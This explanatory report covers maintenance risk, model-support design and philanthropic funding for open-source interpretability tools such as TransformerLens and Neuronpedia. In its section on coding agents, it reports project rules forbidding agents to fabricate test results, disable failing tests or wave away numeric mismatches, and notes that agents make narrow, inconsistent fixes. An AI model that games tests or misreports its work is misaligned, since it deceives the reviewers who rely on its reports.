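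The 2019 study also surveyed people who had taken over surviving projects, and 33 replied. Their most common reason for helping, given by 53%, was that they were using the software themselves. This is fairly encouraging for interpretability libraries, whose users write Python and may need a bug fixed to finish their own research. It is much less encouraging for hosted platforms, whose users can't repair a server they have no access to. Even for ordinary libraries, 19% said that getting access to the main repository had been a barrier, usually because the old maintainers were absent.

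### Work that commit counts miss

Much of a maintainer's work never appears in a commit. Of the 102 TransformerLens pull requests, 29 had not been merged. Somebody may have spent hours reading and testing them, but this work doesn't affect either measure. The same record shows an average of 1.47 comments per pull request and 4.37 per issue for 38 issues, or more than 300 comments in total. If one person writes most of the replies, the project may depend on them even if they write little code.

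Research judgement is also hard to measure. In early 2024, Joseph Bloom was helping Johnny Lin decide what to build for Neuronpedia, testing features and supplying SAEs for the site. The first possible cause of failure Lin listed in his Manifund funding application was too little feedback from researchers. If Bloom had left, the project might have lost much of its knowledge of what researchers needed without any change in its truck factor.

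In the same application, Lin described working weeks of more than 70 hours, which also included product management, communications and looking for grants. In 2023 he had written that he could probably handle the workload, but was starting to think that more than one person should work on the project. He had a reason to emphasize the strain in 2024 because he was asking for money, and he later closed the page because it was out of date. Still, counting his commits would have covered only part of what a replacement needed to learn.

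AI coding assistants make authorship harder to interpret. Git credits the person who commits the code, even if a model wrote it and the person barely read it. The truck factor may then count people who don't understand the files credited to them. But assistants could make a departure less harmful by helping a newcomer learn the code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects estimates of expertise and the truck factor. The question already matters for interpretability software. Neuronpedia's repository was set up for AI agents by April 2026, with an example app that an agent had built from a single prompt, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of its README.

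### Control of accounts and keys

Maintaining a project requires access to its accounts as well as knowledge of its code, and Git doesn't record who has that access. For a library, the most important things to control are the GitHub account and the package's name on PyPI. If the only owner of the name disappears, a successor has to publish under a new name unless PyPI agrees to transfer the old one. Users who install the old name will keep getting the old version, and other libraries that depend on it will have to change their settings to use the new name.

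One developer in the 2019 survey argued that abandonment matters little in open source, because users who need a feature can propose it or make a fork, an independent copy that they develop themselves. Forking works for code under an open licence, but it doesn't give the new developers control of the original name, website or user accounts.

A hosted platform depends on data and accounts as well as code. Neuronpedia's code is under the permissive MIT licence, and its services can run separately and on any cloud provider, so someone else could start a copy. But the copy's database would be empty until they imported the public data, and the code doesn't include the accounts and lists that users have created on the original site. They would also need their own servers and domain name. The server that draws attribution graphs needs a Hugging Face access token from an account with permission to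 use Google's Gemma 2 model. If one person holds the hosting, domain and Hugging Face accounts, the platform can stop even if several other people understand its code.

Moving a repository to an organisation's account can make a project less dependent on one person. nnsight, for example, moved from Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman's personal account to NDIF's. But an organisation can still have only one owner. GitHub's page for the TransformerLens organisation shows no public members, so outsiders can't tell how many people control it.

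Some newer measures take access rights into account. The Linux Foundation's LFX Insights service reports how many active maintainers can merge changes, how quickly they respond and how many organisations contributors come from. OpenDSM, a project outside interpretability, had six such maintainers and contributors from 12 organisations, but still missed the top health rating because of its maintainer coverage. Merge rights show who controls a project better than commits do, but they don't show who controls its package names or servers.

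### A checklist for users and funders

A user can answer the first three questions from public records but usually has to ask the maintainer about the others. A funder can ask about them before making a grant.

1. Who made the commits in the past year? Merge duplicate identities first, and look separately at the code that every feature depends on.
2. Who merged the last 100 pull requests, and who answered the last 20 issues? If it was the same person each time, the project depends on them even if many others write code.
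3. Have any recent contributors changed the central parts of the code? They are more likely to be able to take over than people who fixed one small bug years ago.
4. Can at least two people publish a release? Ask when the second person last did it, because access that nobody has tested may not work.
5. Who owns the GitHub organisation, the package name and the domain? Each should have a second owner who can log in without help from the first.
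6. If the project runs a website, who controls the cloud account, and whose card pays for it? Ask whether a second person has ever restored the database from a backup.
7. Could a new developer install, test and release the software from the written instructions? Documentation was the most common answer when Avelino and colleagues asked developers how to soften the loss of a main author.
8. Who decides which models and methods to support, and who else understands the reasons?
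9. What happens if the primary maintainer doesn't reply for two months? There should be a named person who already has the access and has agreed to step in.

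## Reducing the work of supporting new models

A project depends less on its maintainer if the maintainer has less to do. In a library that gives researchers access to models' internals, much of the recurring work is adding support for new models. Larson called this the single biggest pain point in versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens. When Meyer interviewed users before version 2.0, missing models were among their most common complaints. These are impressions rather than counts of hours, but they make sense because companies keep releasing models and researchers want to study each one as soon as it comes out, whereas fixing a bug is usually a one-off job.

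### One implementation for every model

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens ran every model on `HookedTransformer`, a single implementation of the transformer, the design behind most language models. To add a new family of models, a contributor had to translate its settings into the library's own, rearrange its weights to fit, and write any operation that the common code lacked. The contributor then had to check that the converted model's scores for the next token matched those from Hugging Face's version. Because all the models shared one implementation, an analysis that worked on one worked on all the others.

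The drawback was that TransformerLens contained a second version of every model, which could differ from the original. For example, Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, represents each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside its attention heads. For pair i in a head of width d, the angle at position p is p × b^(−2i/d), where b is a constant called the base. If the TransformerLens version has the wrong base, it still produces text and the hooks still return numbers, but the heads use the wrong angles.

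TransformerLens 2.8.1 corrected the base of the rotary position embeddings for Llama 3.1 and added the rule that model uses to slow some of the rotations so it can handle longer texts. Version 2.15.0 fixed a problem with Llama 3.3 70B, and 2.15.1 corrected the rotations again. Three people contributed these fixes, all to the library's copy of a model that Hugging Face already provided.

At version 2.0, Meyer already wanted contributors to submit a table of scores showing that each new model matched Hugging Face's, but he thought this was too much work to ask for without a tool to produce it. Version 2.8.1 included a notebook for such comparisons. He also listed three ways to make new models easier to add: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that people could publish themselves, and settings that several models could share. He thought it very likely that none of them would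 be the solution, but version 3 uses the first two.

### How TransformerBridge works

Version 3.0, from April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's implementation of a model and adds hooks to it. Loading Llama 3.1 this way takes five steps:

1. The library loads the model from Hugging Face, including Hugging Face's code for running it.
2. The model's configuration gives its architecture as `LlamaForCausalLM`. The library looks up the architecture adapter for that name. An architecture adapter is code that maps one family of models onto a common set of hooks without reimplementing the model.
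3. The adapter lists where Hugging Face's code keeps each standard part, and the library puts a wrapper around each one.
4. Each wrapper adds hooks with uniform names, `hook_in` for the numbers entering a part and `hook_out` for those leaving it.
5. When a researcher runs the model, Hugging Face's code does most of the computing, and the wrappers pass the activations to her functions.

The mappings for Llama and GPT-2 in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* show how differently two models can label the same parts:

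| Part | Common name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns tokens into vectors | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| Stack of layers | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| Attention in each layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
| Queries, keys and values | `q`, `k`, `v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `c_attn`, all three together |
| Last normalisation | `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
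| Turns vectors into scores | `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

An adapter also has rules for rearranging weights. Llama stores a layer's query weights as one matrix with n × h rows and m columns, where n is the number of heads, h is the width of each head, and m is the width of the vectors that pass between layers. The adapter turns this into n matrices of size m × h, so a researcher can look up the weights of a single head by its number.

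The Llama adapter points to Hugging Face's own component for the rotations. It doesn't contain the base or the rule for long texts, so a contributor can't copy them wrongly. Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Granite follow much the same pattern as Llama, and a contributor can start from the existing adapter. TransformerLens describes the work as "mostly bookkeeping".

Supporting a new model still takes more work than the original plan suggested. The bridge's funding proposal on Manifund promised that people could use any architecture by configuring one file. According to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for AI coding agents, a finished adapter needs its own file, registration in four places, a test that the scores match Hugging Face's, and a run of the verification suite. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to publish an adapter as a separate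 package instead of adding it to the library, which saves the maintainers work but leaves the author responsible for testing it.

The bridge also hasn't removed all reimplementation. To give access to the steps inside attention, it recomputes some of them with its own code, which can be wrong. When a contributor added GLM-4.7-Flash in 2026, the checks showed that the bridge ignored a setting that determines which numbers the model rotates together. The bridge's results for parts of the model were off by about 0.005, according to TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. The old Llama code had the same kind of error, but this time the faulty component was shared, so the fix also corrected the tests for DeepSeek-V3.

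### What "supported" and "verified" mean

Larson wrote that version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, while version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models. This comparison probably overstates the growth a little, because one family can include several architectures. For example, Qwen 3.5's mixture-of-experts models count as two architectures, one for text only and one for text and images.

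A model counts as supported if the library has an adapter for its architecture, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of tested models. According to TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper*, a script searches Hugging Face for such models and adds them to the list, which the verification suite can then check. Verification is a separate step in which someone loads a particular model and runs tests, including comparisons with Hugging Face's version. The table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* gives each model's status, verification date and text-quality score, which the project tests only in English.

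The contributor who added MiniMax-M2 tested the adapter on a tiny version of the model with random weights, and its scores matched Hugging Face's exactly. The real models have more than 100 billion parameters, so the contributor listed them as unverified until someone with larger hardware could run them. The tiny version is a good test of whether the adapter connects the right parts, since the full-size models use the same code, but it can't show whether those models will load and run properly.

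A low score can also be misleading. M2M100, a translation model, scored 38.6 for text quality because the test didn't specify which language to translate into. Its output was identical to the Hugging Face version's, and it translated correctly when given a target language. Researchers should look up the exact model they plan to use and read any note beside it. If the model has no verification date, they can run a few prompts through both the TransformerLens and Hugging Face versions and compare the scores.

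### Keeping old code working

A new design helps future users but can break existing users' code. At version 2.0, Meyer adopted semantic versioning, which allows breaking changes only when the first part of the version number goes up. The second part goes up when maintainers add something, and the third when they only fix a bug. A researcher on version 3.1 should be able to install 3.5 without rewriting anything. Meyer deprecated two features at version 2.0, and they kept working until Larson removed them in 3.0.

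The versioning convention covers names and functions but not results. The correction to Llama 3.1's rotary base changed only the third part of the version number, but it could change the activations in every layer. A researcher who wants to reproduce a result therefore needs the exact version of the library, not just one that runs the same code.

Moving to the bridge can change results too. For a simple program, the new loading code is short:

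```python
# TransformerLens 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

# TransformerLens 3
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The last line matters because `HookedTransformer` rewrote a model's weights as it loaded them, while the bridge leaves them alone unless the user asks for this processing. For example, a normalisation layer multiplies its normalised values x by learned scales g before the next layer applies its weights W. Since W(g ⊙ x) = (W diag(g))x, `HookedTransformer` could merge g into W, which changed the activations between the two layers but not the model's final scores. Without the last line, an old notebook may run normally but return different activations, according to TransformerLens.

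Some users couldn't switch to the bridge at first because it lacked four of the old loading options, including the one for spreading a model over several GPUs, which very large models need. The developers had added multi-GPU loading by September 2026.

During the transition, the maintainers have to support two systems. Old hook names still work because the library translates them into the new ones. Larson expects to keep this translation throughout version 3, but he has warned that it takes a lot of work to maintain and that he may remove it in version 4. A contributor who changes how `HookedTransformer` behaves also has to change the bridge if it has the same feature.

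Tests are meant to catch damage to old code, but they protect `HookedTransformer` less because the developers have disabled its main end-to-end tests. According to *AGENTS.md*, changes to it now need extra manual care. An accidental break is therefore more likely to reach users of SAELens and circuit-tracer, which still build on `HookedTransformer`.

### Dependence on Hugging Face

The old design already loaded weights and settings from Hugging Face. The bridge also relies on the internal layout of Hugging Face's code, which the company can change without altering how most people use it. If a new version renames `self_attn`, for instance, someone has to update the Llama adapter.

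According to *AGENTS.md*, every minor release of Transformers can break an adapter's mapping, and by autumn 2026 these releases came about every two weeks. TransformerLens requires Transformers 5.4.0 or later but sets no maximum version, so a new user may install a version that the maintainers haven't tested. A maximum would prevent this, but it would also keep users from new models until the maintainers raised it.

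To move to Transformers version 5, the developers had to look for a rotation setting in a new place, convert tokens back into text differently, and rename the setting for the download location. They also made the tests retry after failed connections to Hugging Face. TransformerLens' *Tests — AGENTS.md* tells contributors to test against the real Hugging Face site rather than an imitation. This catches changes that an imitation would miss, but an outage can delay work on the library.

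On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 and said Hugging Face would remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem. Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that developers would not have to use Nvidia hardware. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026), updated on 14 September, still described the purchase as pending.

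The immediate risk to TransformerLens is small. Transformers is open source, so others could fork it if Nvidia neglected it or took it in a direction they disliked. The fork would need its own maintainers to keep up with new models, as Hugging Face does now. Replacing the Hugging Face website would be much harder, because it holds the weights, controls access to restricted models and supplies the files for the library's tests.

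### A second engine at Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's interp-engine runs models on vLLM by default, rather than on Hugging Face's code. Standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, so Lin's team had to extend it to reach the engine's other hook points, including several inside attention.

The main gain from interp-engine is speed. Lin reported that it had more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. When generating a single response in a demonstration, it was about seven times as fast and gave the same output. These are the developers' own benchmarks, though the full results are public. Speed matters much more to a website with many visitors than to a researcher studying one prompt. TransformerBridge uses a simpler and usually slower method of computing attention because its hooks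 need the attention patterns, which faster methods don't keep.

Having two engines means doing some work twice, such as adding hooks for an unusual kind of attention. When vLLM changes, Lin's team also has to check that its extensions still work. But each engine can be checked against the other, and Lin plans to repeat the comparisons periodically. Neuronpedia also depends less on Hugging Face's model code, although it still needs a source for the weights.

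Whether this is worth it depends on how long the team can support the engine. The team has a strong reason to maintain the parts Neuronpedia uses, but less reason to maintain the parts only outside researchers need.

### Whether coding agents make upkeep cheap

Both projects use AI to write code. Lin says his team built interp-engine "with carefully directed and validated AI assistance". In April, Larson was working on a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the first version of an adapter. By September, contributors using Anthropic's coding agent could run `/add-model-support` with a model's name, and the agent would follow the project's instructions for writing and testing an adapter.

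Writing adapters is well suited to AI agents because most adapters resemble an existing one, and the results can be compared exactly with Hugging Face's version of the model. In 2026, a contributor added adapters for more than ten model families in a single proposal, with Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author. The families ranged from GPT-1 to recent models from China and South Korea. Under the old design, each would have needed its own code in the common implementation. The work also uncovered bugs in shared code, including one that crashed text generation in models that combine attention with another way of carrying information through a text.

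Agents have helped less with deciding whether a change to an interpretability tool is right, which is part of upkeep, than with building the tool. Lin and colleagues wrote in April that building one was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", which may be true of a first version. The instructions in *AGENTS.md* forbid agents to invent test results, to disable a failing test so that the checks pass, or to dismiss a difference in the numbers as rounding error without evidence. According to the same file, reviewers will run the tests again, so an agent's report doesn't save them that work.

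One change to TransformerLens in 2026 shows how much work can be left for the reviewer. A contributor, working partly with Claude, wrote code to load saved files for the Jacobian lens, a method for interpreting a model's intermediate activations. Larson reviewed the code, and the contributor revised it three times in response. The early code looked for one value under the wrong name and expected another that real files don't contain, so it would have rejected real files. A test based on the same mistaken format could have passed, so catching the errors required someone who knew what real files looked like.

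Hugging Face has the same problem on a larger scale. Its *Transformers documentation* says that the company used to accept small corrections but no longer has time for them because of the "current flood" of contributions. It warns that coding agents often look at code too narrowly and fix one model in a way that makes it inconsistent with the others, and that they tend to report theoretical bugs that rarely cause trouble in practice. Inconsistent model code in Transformers makes TransformerLens adapters harder to write.

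Agents are therefore likely to save the most time where a project can check their work automatically, as when it compares a new adapter's scores with the original model's. They save much less when the reviewer has to judge a new design or decide whether a feature is worth supporting for years. If agents let many more people submit code to a library with one primary maintainer, the maintainer may have more work than before. A project can limit this by asking for evidence before review, such as matching scores, and by turning down features that nobody has agreed to maintain.

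## Budgeting and raising philanthropic money

Adapters and coding agents can reduce the hours a project needs, but somebody still has to review the work and answer users, and that person needs an income. Charitable funds and individual donors have provided the money for many of these projects. Maintainers rarely publish their budgets, but Johnny Lin and Bryce Meyer published theirs when they asked for donations.

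### What a year of work costs

In early 2024 Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. His request on Manifund gives most of the costs by the month:

| Item | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $60,000 |
| Contractors, possibly including an intern | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 | $60,000 to $84,000 |
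| Total | | $222,000 to $270,000 |

According to the request, this year would run from February 2023 to February 2024. Lin probably meant February 2024 to February 2025, because he also wrote that all his earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024.

The biggest item is tax, at $90,000. That is 36% of the $250,000 grant, so Lin may have calculated it as if the whole grant were his personal income. Self-employed people in the United States can usually deduct business costs such as servers and contractors, which would have lowered the bill. But Lin warned that the tax could also be higher, because he would pay it as a contractor, not an employee.

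Lin described $250,000 as close to the minimum he needed to run the site. He would have preferred $500,000 so he could hand some of his many jobs to contractors. Server costs were also low because Neuronpedia was still hosting data for GPT-2 Small, which an ordinary processor can more or less handle. Even the larger GPT-2 XL would have needed an expensive GPU. Neuronpedia has since added models many times that size, so its server costs in 2026 could be very different.

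Meyer asked for much less. In 2025 he requested $10,000 on Manifund for two months of his own work on TransformerBridge, and $3,000 for Fabian, a developer he was mentoring. If donors met the full goal of $30,000, he could manage TransformerLens for the rest of the year. He asked for no money for servers, because the library runs on its users' machines.

For comparison, the last five rows below show pre-tax stipends to individuals from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that pays for work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list those from the following 11 months.

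| Recipient | Work | Amount | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny Lin (request, 2024) | Running Neuronpedia, including servers and contractors | $250,000 | 12 | $20,833 |
| Bryce Meyer (request, 2025) | TransformerBridge | $10,000 | 2 | $5,000 |
| Said Achmiz (LTFF, April 2023) | Developing and maintaining online resources | $60,000 | 12 | $5,000 |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev (LTFF, July 2023) | Interpretability research and open-source tools | $35,000 | 6 | $5,833 |
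| Logan Smith (LTFF, October 2023) | Research on SAEs | $40,000 | 6 | $6,667 |
| Joseph Bloom (LTFF, February 2023) | Interpretability research | $50,000 | 6 | $8,333 |

Lin's living costs and taxes total $12,500 to $14,500 a month, well above any of the stipends. Part of the gap may come from how he estimated tax. Meyer also received $50,000 from the LTFF in 2023, but the fund didn't publish how long the grant was meant to last. It would come to $8,333 a month over six months, or $4,167 a month over a year.

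The LTFF often offers people about 70% of what they would earn for similar work in industry. At that rate, $5,000 a month corresponds to an industry salary of about $86,000 a year, which is low for an experienced software engineer in the United States, though Meyer didn't say how many hours a week the money would cover.

A stipend also has to cover costs that an employer would normally pay. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's fund managers, wrote in 2023 that self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more because of costs such as health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. For a maintainer who could earn $120,000 in industry, the 70% rule gives $84,000, and Habryka's addition raises this to between $100,800 and $117,600. Asking for only $84,000 would therefore mean a pay cut of more than 30%.

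### Applying to a fund

An applicant to the LTFF proposes a project and a budget. One fund manager compares this budget with the market rate for the work and may change the amount, which two senior people then review. Bergal and colleagues explain that managers are more likely to cut a request that seems too high than to raise one that seems too low. Maintainers who underestimate their costs will therefore probably receive too little money.

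LTFF grants became harder to get in 2023. The fund accepted 37% of applications in the earlier period but only 19% (159 of 825) in the later one, when its average grant was about $38,000. Acceptances fell partly because the fund was short of money. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, after spending about $1 million a month that spring, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met its standard. A maintainer with a good application could therefore wait months for reasons unrelated to the project.

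The LTFF also became somewhat stricter about interpretability, because other funders and employers had become more interested in it. This is a reasonable argument about research, but the upkeep of research tools may not have become any easier to fund.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, a one-year grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that builds and maintains about 15 websites and other projects for the AI safety community. One of the fund's managers strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it weren't convinced that it met the fund's standard. Habryka argued that good infrastructure often helps many people in ways that are hard to document. Others worried that the group was working on too many things and that poor websites could put newcomers off the field.

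The managers voted to approve the grant. The fund tends to approve a project if one manager is very enthusiastic and the rest are neutral. A library's maintainer may therefore benefit more from one reviewer who has relied on the library than from mild approval from everyone. Specific examples of research that the library made possible also help, since its benefits are otherwise easy to overlook.

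Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, uses a more formal method to distribute some of his donations. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve assessors took part that year. For each application, an assessor specifies a marginal utility function, which gives the value of each additional dollar at every level of funding. Tallinn does the same for the assessors, stating how much he values letting each allocate more of his money. Software combines these judgements into recommended grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

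As a simplified example, suppose a single assessor values the first $50,000 for a library at 10 points per $1,000, because it would keep the maintainer working, and the next $100,000 at 3 points per $1,000, because it would pay for new features. She values any money for a second project at 5 points per $1,000. If she has $120,000 to allocate, the library gets its first $50,000 and the second project gets the other $70,000. A maintainer applying to a fund like this should therefore explain what the smallest useful grant would pay for, as well as what the full amount would.

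Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, received a recommendation of $133,000 in that round. Assessors in the main track recommended $86,000 of this, and the other $47,000 came from a calculated average of all the assessors' judgements. The two smaller tracks, on fairness and freedom, recommended nothing. Decode also got a $20,000 speculation grant, an advance that the fund can pay before a round ends. Such advances normally count towards the final amount, and they matter because the fund ran its full process only once that year.

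In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which could be difficult for small software projects. An applicant receives the pledged money only after raising money from other donors, at a rate such as one dollar from Tallinn for each outside dollar. At that rate, a project would need to raise $60,000 elsewhere to collect a $60,000 pledge. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended as matching pledges. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a better evaluation.

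Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes larger and longer grants. It recommended $1,095,017 over two years (about $45,600 a month) to Northeastern University for David Bau's research on interpreting language models, and $737,000 over two years (about $30,700 a month) for a research group led by Atticus Geiger. Grants of this size can pay for several people, but they suit a group that already has an institution to hire staff and handle the accounts, which an independent maintainer usually lacks.

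Some of these funders get money from one another. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, although the LTFF has since tried to reduce this dependence. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $90,000 for Manifund, the platform on which several of these projects had raised money. A maintainer with grants from three organisations may therefore still rely on a few wealthy donors.

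### Regrants and retroactive grants

A regrant is a grant chosen by someone who has been given a budget to distribute by a funder. Manifund calls these people regrantors. An applicant posts a short description of the project, its costs, the team and the ways it could fail, and regrantors can fund all or part of the project. Regrantors often explain their decisions in public comments.

This can take much less effort than a full application, particularly if the regrantor already knows the project. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, suggested that Meyer apply and gave $13,000, the exact cost of the two months' work. Nanda wrote in a comment on Manifund that he had also asked David Chanin to apply for money for SAELens, and he funded that request in full. He did so partly because Curt Tigges, who had provided most of Decode's research expertise, was leaving. Nanda thought Chanin could fill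 this gap and complement Lin's engineering skills.

A regrant can also have a narrow purpose. Decode used Manifund to ask for money to generate pages for Gemma Scope, an earlier set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. It planned to make 40 million pages, each with an AI-written explanation of a feature, and had already finished about 20% of them. All the money would go on computing, so Decode expected to break even. The request included nothing for storing the pages and keeping them working in later years, so a maintainer who accepts such a grant needs another source of money for that.

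Austin Chen, another regrantor, supported the request but found the description a little sparse. He asked Lin to link to the finished data so that donors could see what they had paid for. Lin had left out details partly because he worried that Google DeepMind might not want them public. He added more after Chen's comment.

A retroactive grant pays for work that someone has already done. In 2023 Chen gave Lin $2,500 for the first version of Neuronpedia. Chen liked that Lin had built a working demonstration before asking for money, which let Chen judge the website itself. He estimated that three or four weeks of engineering at that quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000, so the grant covered between an eighth and a quarter of its value. Retroactive grants carry little risk for the donor, but the developer has to pay the costs first and may never get them back.

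### Public donations and fiscal sponsors

Anyone can donate to Decode through its page on Every.org, a donation website. The only donor named there is Chanin, who develops SAELens. Others may have given anonymously, but small public donations don't appear to be a major source of income. Researchers who use a free tool may assume that somebody else is paying for it, and many have no budget to donate from. Neuronpedia doesn't earn money from its users either. According to its January 2025 terms of use, it has no advertising and "no method or plans for monetization".

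Decode receives donations through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Because the money goes to an organisation, maintainers don't have to report the money spent on servers on their personal tax returns. Fiscal sponsors usually keep a percentage of donations for their work.

A budget has to include that fee. If p, s and c are the monthly costs of pay, servers and contractors, m is the number of months and f is the sponsor's fee as a fraction of the grant, the maintainer needs to ask for:

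G = m × (p + s + c) ÷ (1 − f)

For example, a project that spends $8,000 a month on pay, $1,000 on servers and $1,000 on contractors needs $120,000 a year. If an 8% fee is taken out of the grant, the project has to ask for about $130,400. If the maintainer forgets the fee and asks for $120,000, the project gets $110,400 and runs out of money about a month early.

Projects that share a sponsor also share the risk of it failing. In its 2024 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund names Ashgro as the recipient of the money for Decode and three other organisations, and of half the money for a fifth. If Ashgro closed or had to freeze its accounts, all five could lose access to their funds at the same time, even if their donors wanted to keep giving. Before signing an agreement, a maintainer should ask how the project could move its money to another sponsor.

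### Who has received what

The amounts below come from the funders' own records, except for the $25,000, which Lin mentioned in a reply on Manifund. Some years are approximate because Manifund shows only roughly how long ago a payment was made.

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Joseph Bloom | LTFF | $50,000 | Research for six months |
| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 | Software (retroactive) |
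| 2023 | Neuronpedia | Effective Ventures | $25,000 | Software, probably for three months |
| August 2023 | Bryce Meyer | LTFF | $50,000 | Software |
| 2024 | Neuronpedia | LTFF | Not established | Software |
| 2024 | Tom McGrath, working with Joseph Bloom | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $4,000 | Research (training open SAEs) |
| 2024 | Decode Research | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 | General support |
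| 2025 | TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $13,000 | Software |
| 2025 | SAELens and other Decode projects | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 | Software |
| After November 2022 | David Bau's group | Open Philanthropy | $1,095,017 | Research for two years |
| Not established | Atticus Geiger's group | Open Philanthropy | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring for two years |
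| Not established | EleutherAI's interpretability team | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Not established | Christopher Potts's group at Stanford | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The known grants for software and general support total $230,300, spread across three projects and about three years. That is less than Lin asked for to run Neuronpedia for one year. The real total is higher because this figure excludes the LTFF's 2024 grant to Neuronpedia, which Lin confirmed without giving the amount. Other grants may also be missing, because the LTFF lets grantees remain anonymous or stay out of its public reports altogether.

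The two Open Philanthropy grants come to about $1.83 million, eight times as much. They are for research, but research groups often produce software too. Bau's group helped create nnsight, which also has federal funding, and Geiger and Potts helped write pyvene. Research grants are a good way to get a new tool built, because the researchers need it for their own experiments, but they are less reliable for upkeep. Once the experiments are over, the researchers have little reason to fix a bug that affects only outside users, and their next grant will probably be for a new question.

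Neuronpedia's early history shows how research money can fail to reach the software that depends on it. In October 2023 the LTFF gave Hoagy Cunningham $35,923 and Aidan Ewart $7,929 for research. Both had helped supply Neuronpedia's first SAE features. At about the same time, Lin was paying some of the site's bills himself. Similarly, the Manifund proposal for the McGrath grant budgeted for computing, to find good settings for SAEs and train a set of them. Bloom, who then owned SAELens, was a collaborator, but the proposal included no money for maintaining it.

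Funders' own records are also safer to rely on than lists compiled by other people. One such list dates Meyer's $50,000 LTFF grant to April 2023, but the LTFF's own report dates it to August 2023, and its list of earlier grants doesn't name him. Meyer didn't become the primary maintainer of TransformerLens until about a year after April 2023, and the grant's stated purpose was to build and improve open-source interpretability tools, without naming a library. It would therefore be a mistake to count the grant as part of the cost of running TransformerLens.

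### Gaps between grants

Lin's first grants lasted only a few months. In a 2023 post about Neuronpedia on an effective altruism forum, he wrote that a three-month grant was about to end. He had already spent his own money on servers and other bills. He asked readers to recommend him for grants and said he was open to investors buying a share of the project, though he doubted an AI safety game would beat the stock market.

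A few months later, on 9 February 2024, Lin was again funding Neuronpedia himself and had just applied to the LTFF and an OpenAI grant programme. The LTFF eventually approved his application. Until then, the site stayed online because Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded several apps, was able and willing to pay for it. A student or a maintainer with less money might have had to shut it down or take another job.

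Short grants also take time away from the software. In the period up to April 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days, so a maintainer with a two-month grant would have to apply for the next one by about the end of the first month, before having much to show for it. Even then, about half of applicants would hear back after their grant had ended, and most would be turned down. It would be safer to apply to several funders at once and keep a few months' costs in reserve, but few funders pay for a reserve unless the budget includes one.

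Short grants let a donor test a new project cheaply and leave room for it to change direction. Neuronpedia started as a game and became a research platform within about a year, so a three-year grant for the game might have been a waste. The case for short grants is weaker for a library that hundreds of other projects already use, because its users need it to work next year whatever the maintainer decides to build next, and the donor can already see whether it is useful.

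### Depending on one regrantor

Both 2025 software grants in the table came from Nanda. When he funded TransformerLens, he wrote that he had created the library but had not been involved for some time. He added that several of his own projects would benefit from the new version, as a side effect of helping the whole field, and that he had no financial interest in it.

The main argument for this arrangement is that Nanda knows the subject. He had often heard researchers complain about the problem TransformerBridge was meant to solve, and he knew enough about Decode to see what it would lose when Tigges left. Generalist funders find such decisions harder. Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF report's main author, praised the SAE work the fund had supported, but a senior AI safety researcher strongly disagreed with him about how important it was compared with Anthropic's work. Zhang admitted he lacked the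 technical knowledge to settle the question.

A regrantor can also act quickly, since no committee has to agree. Manifund publishes the payments and comments, so outsiders can see and judge Nanda's conflict of interest, which they couldn't do with an anonymous grant.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. Nanda invited the TransformerLens, SAELens and Gemma Scope applications, so he might never have invited the developers of a good project that he hadn't noticed or didn't find interesting. His job also creates a possible conflict of interest, because he leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which released Gemma Scope. He said he expected to fund at least part of the Gemma Scope pages, but his list of payments on Manifund doesn't include any for them, so the money may have come from someone else.

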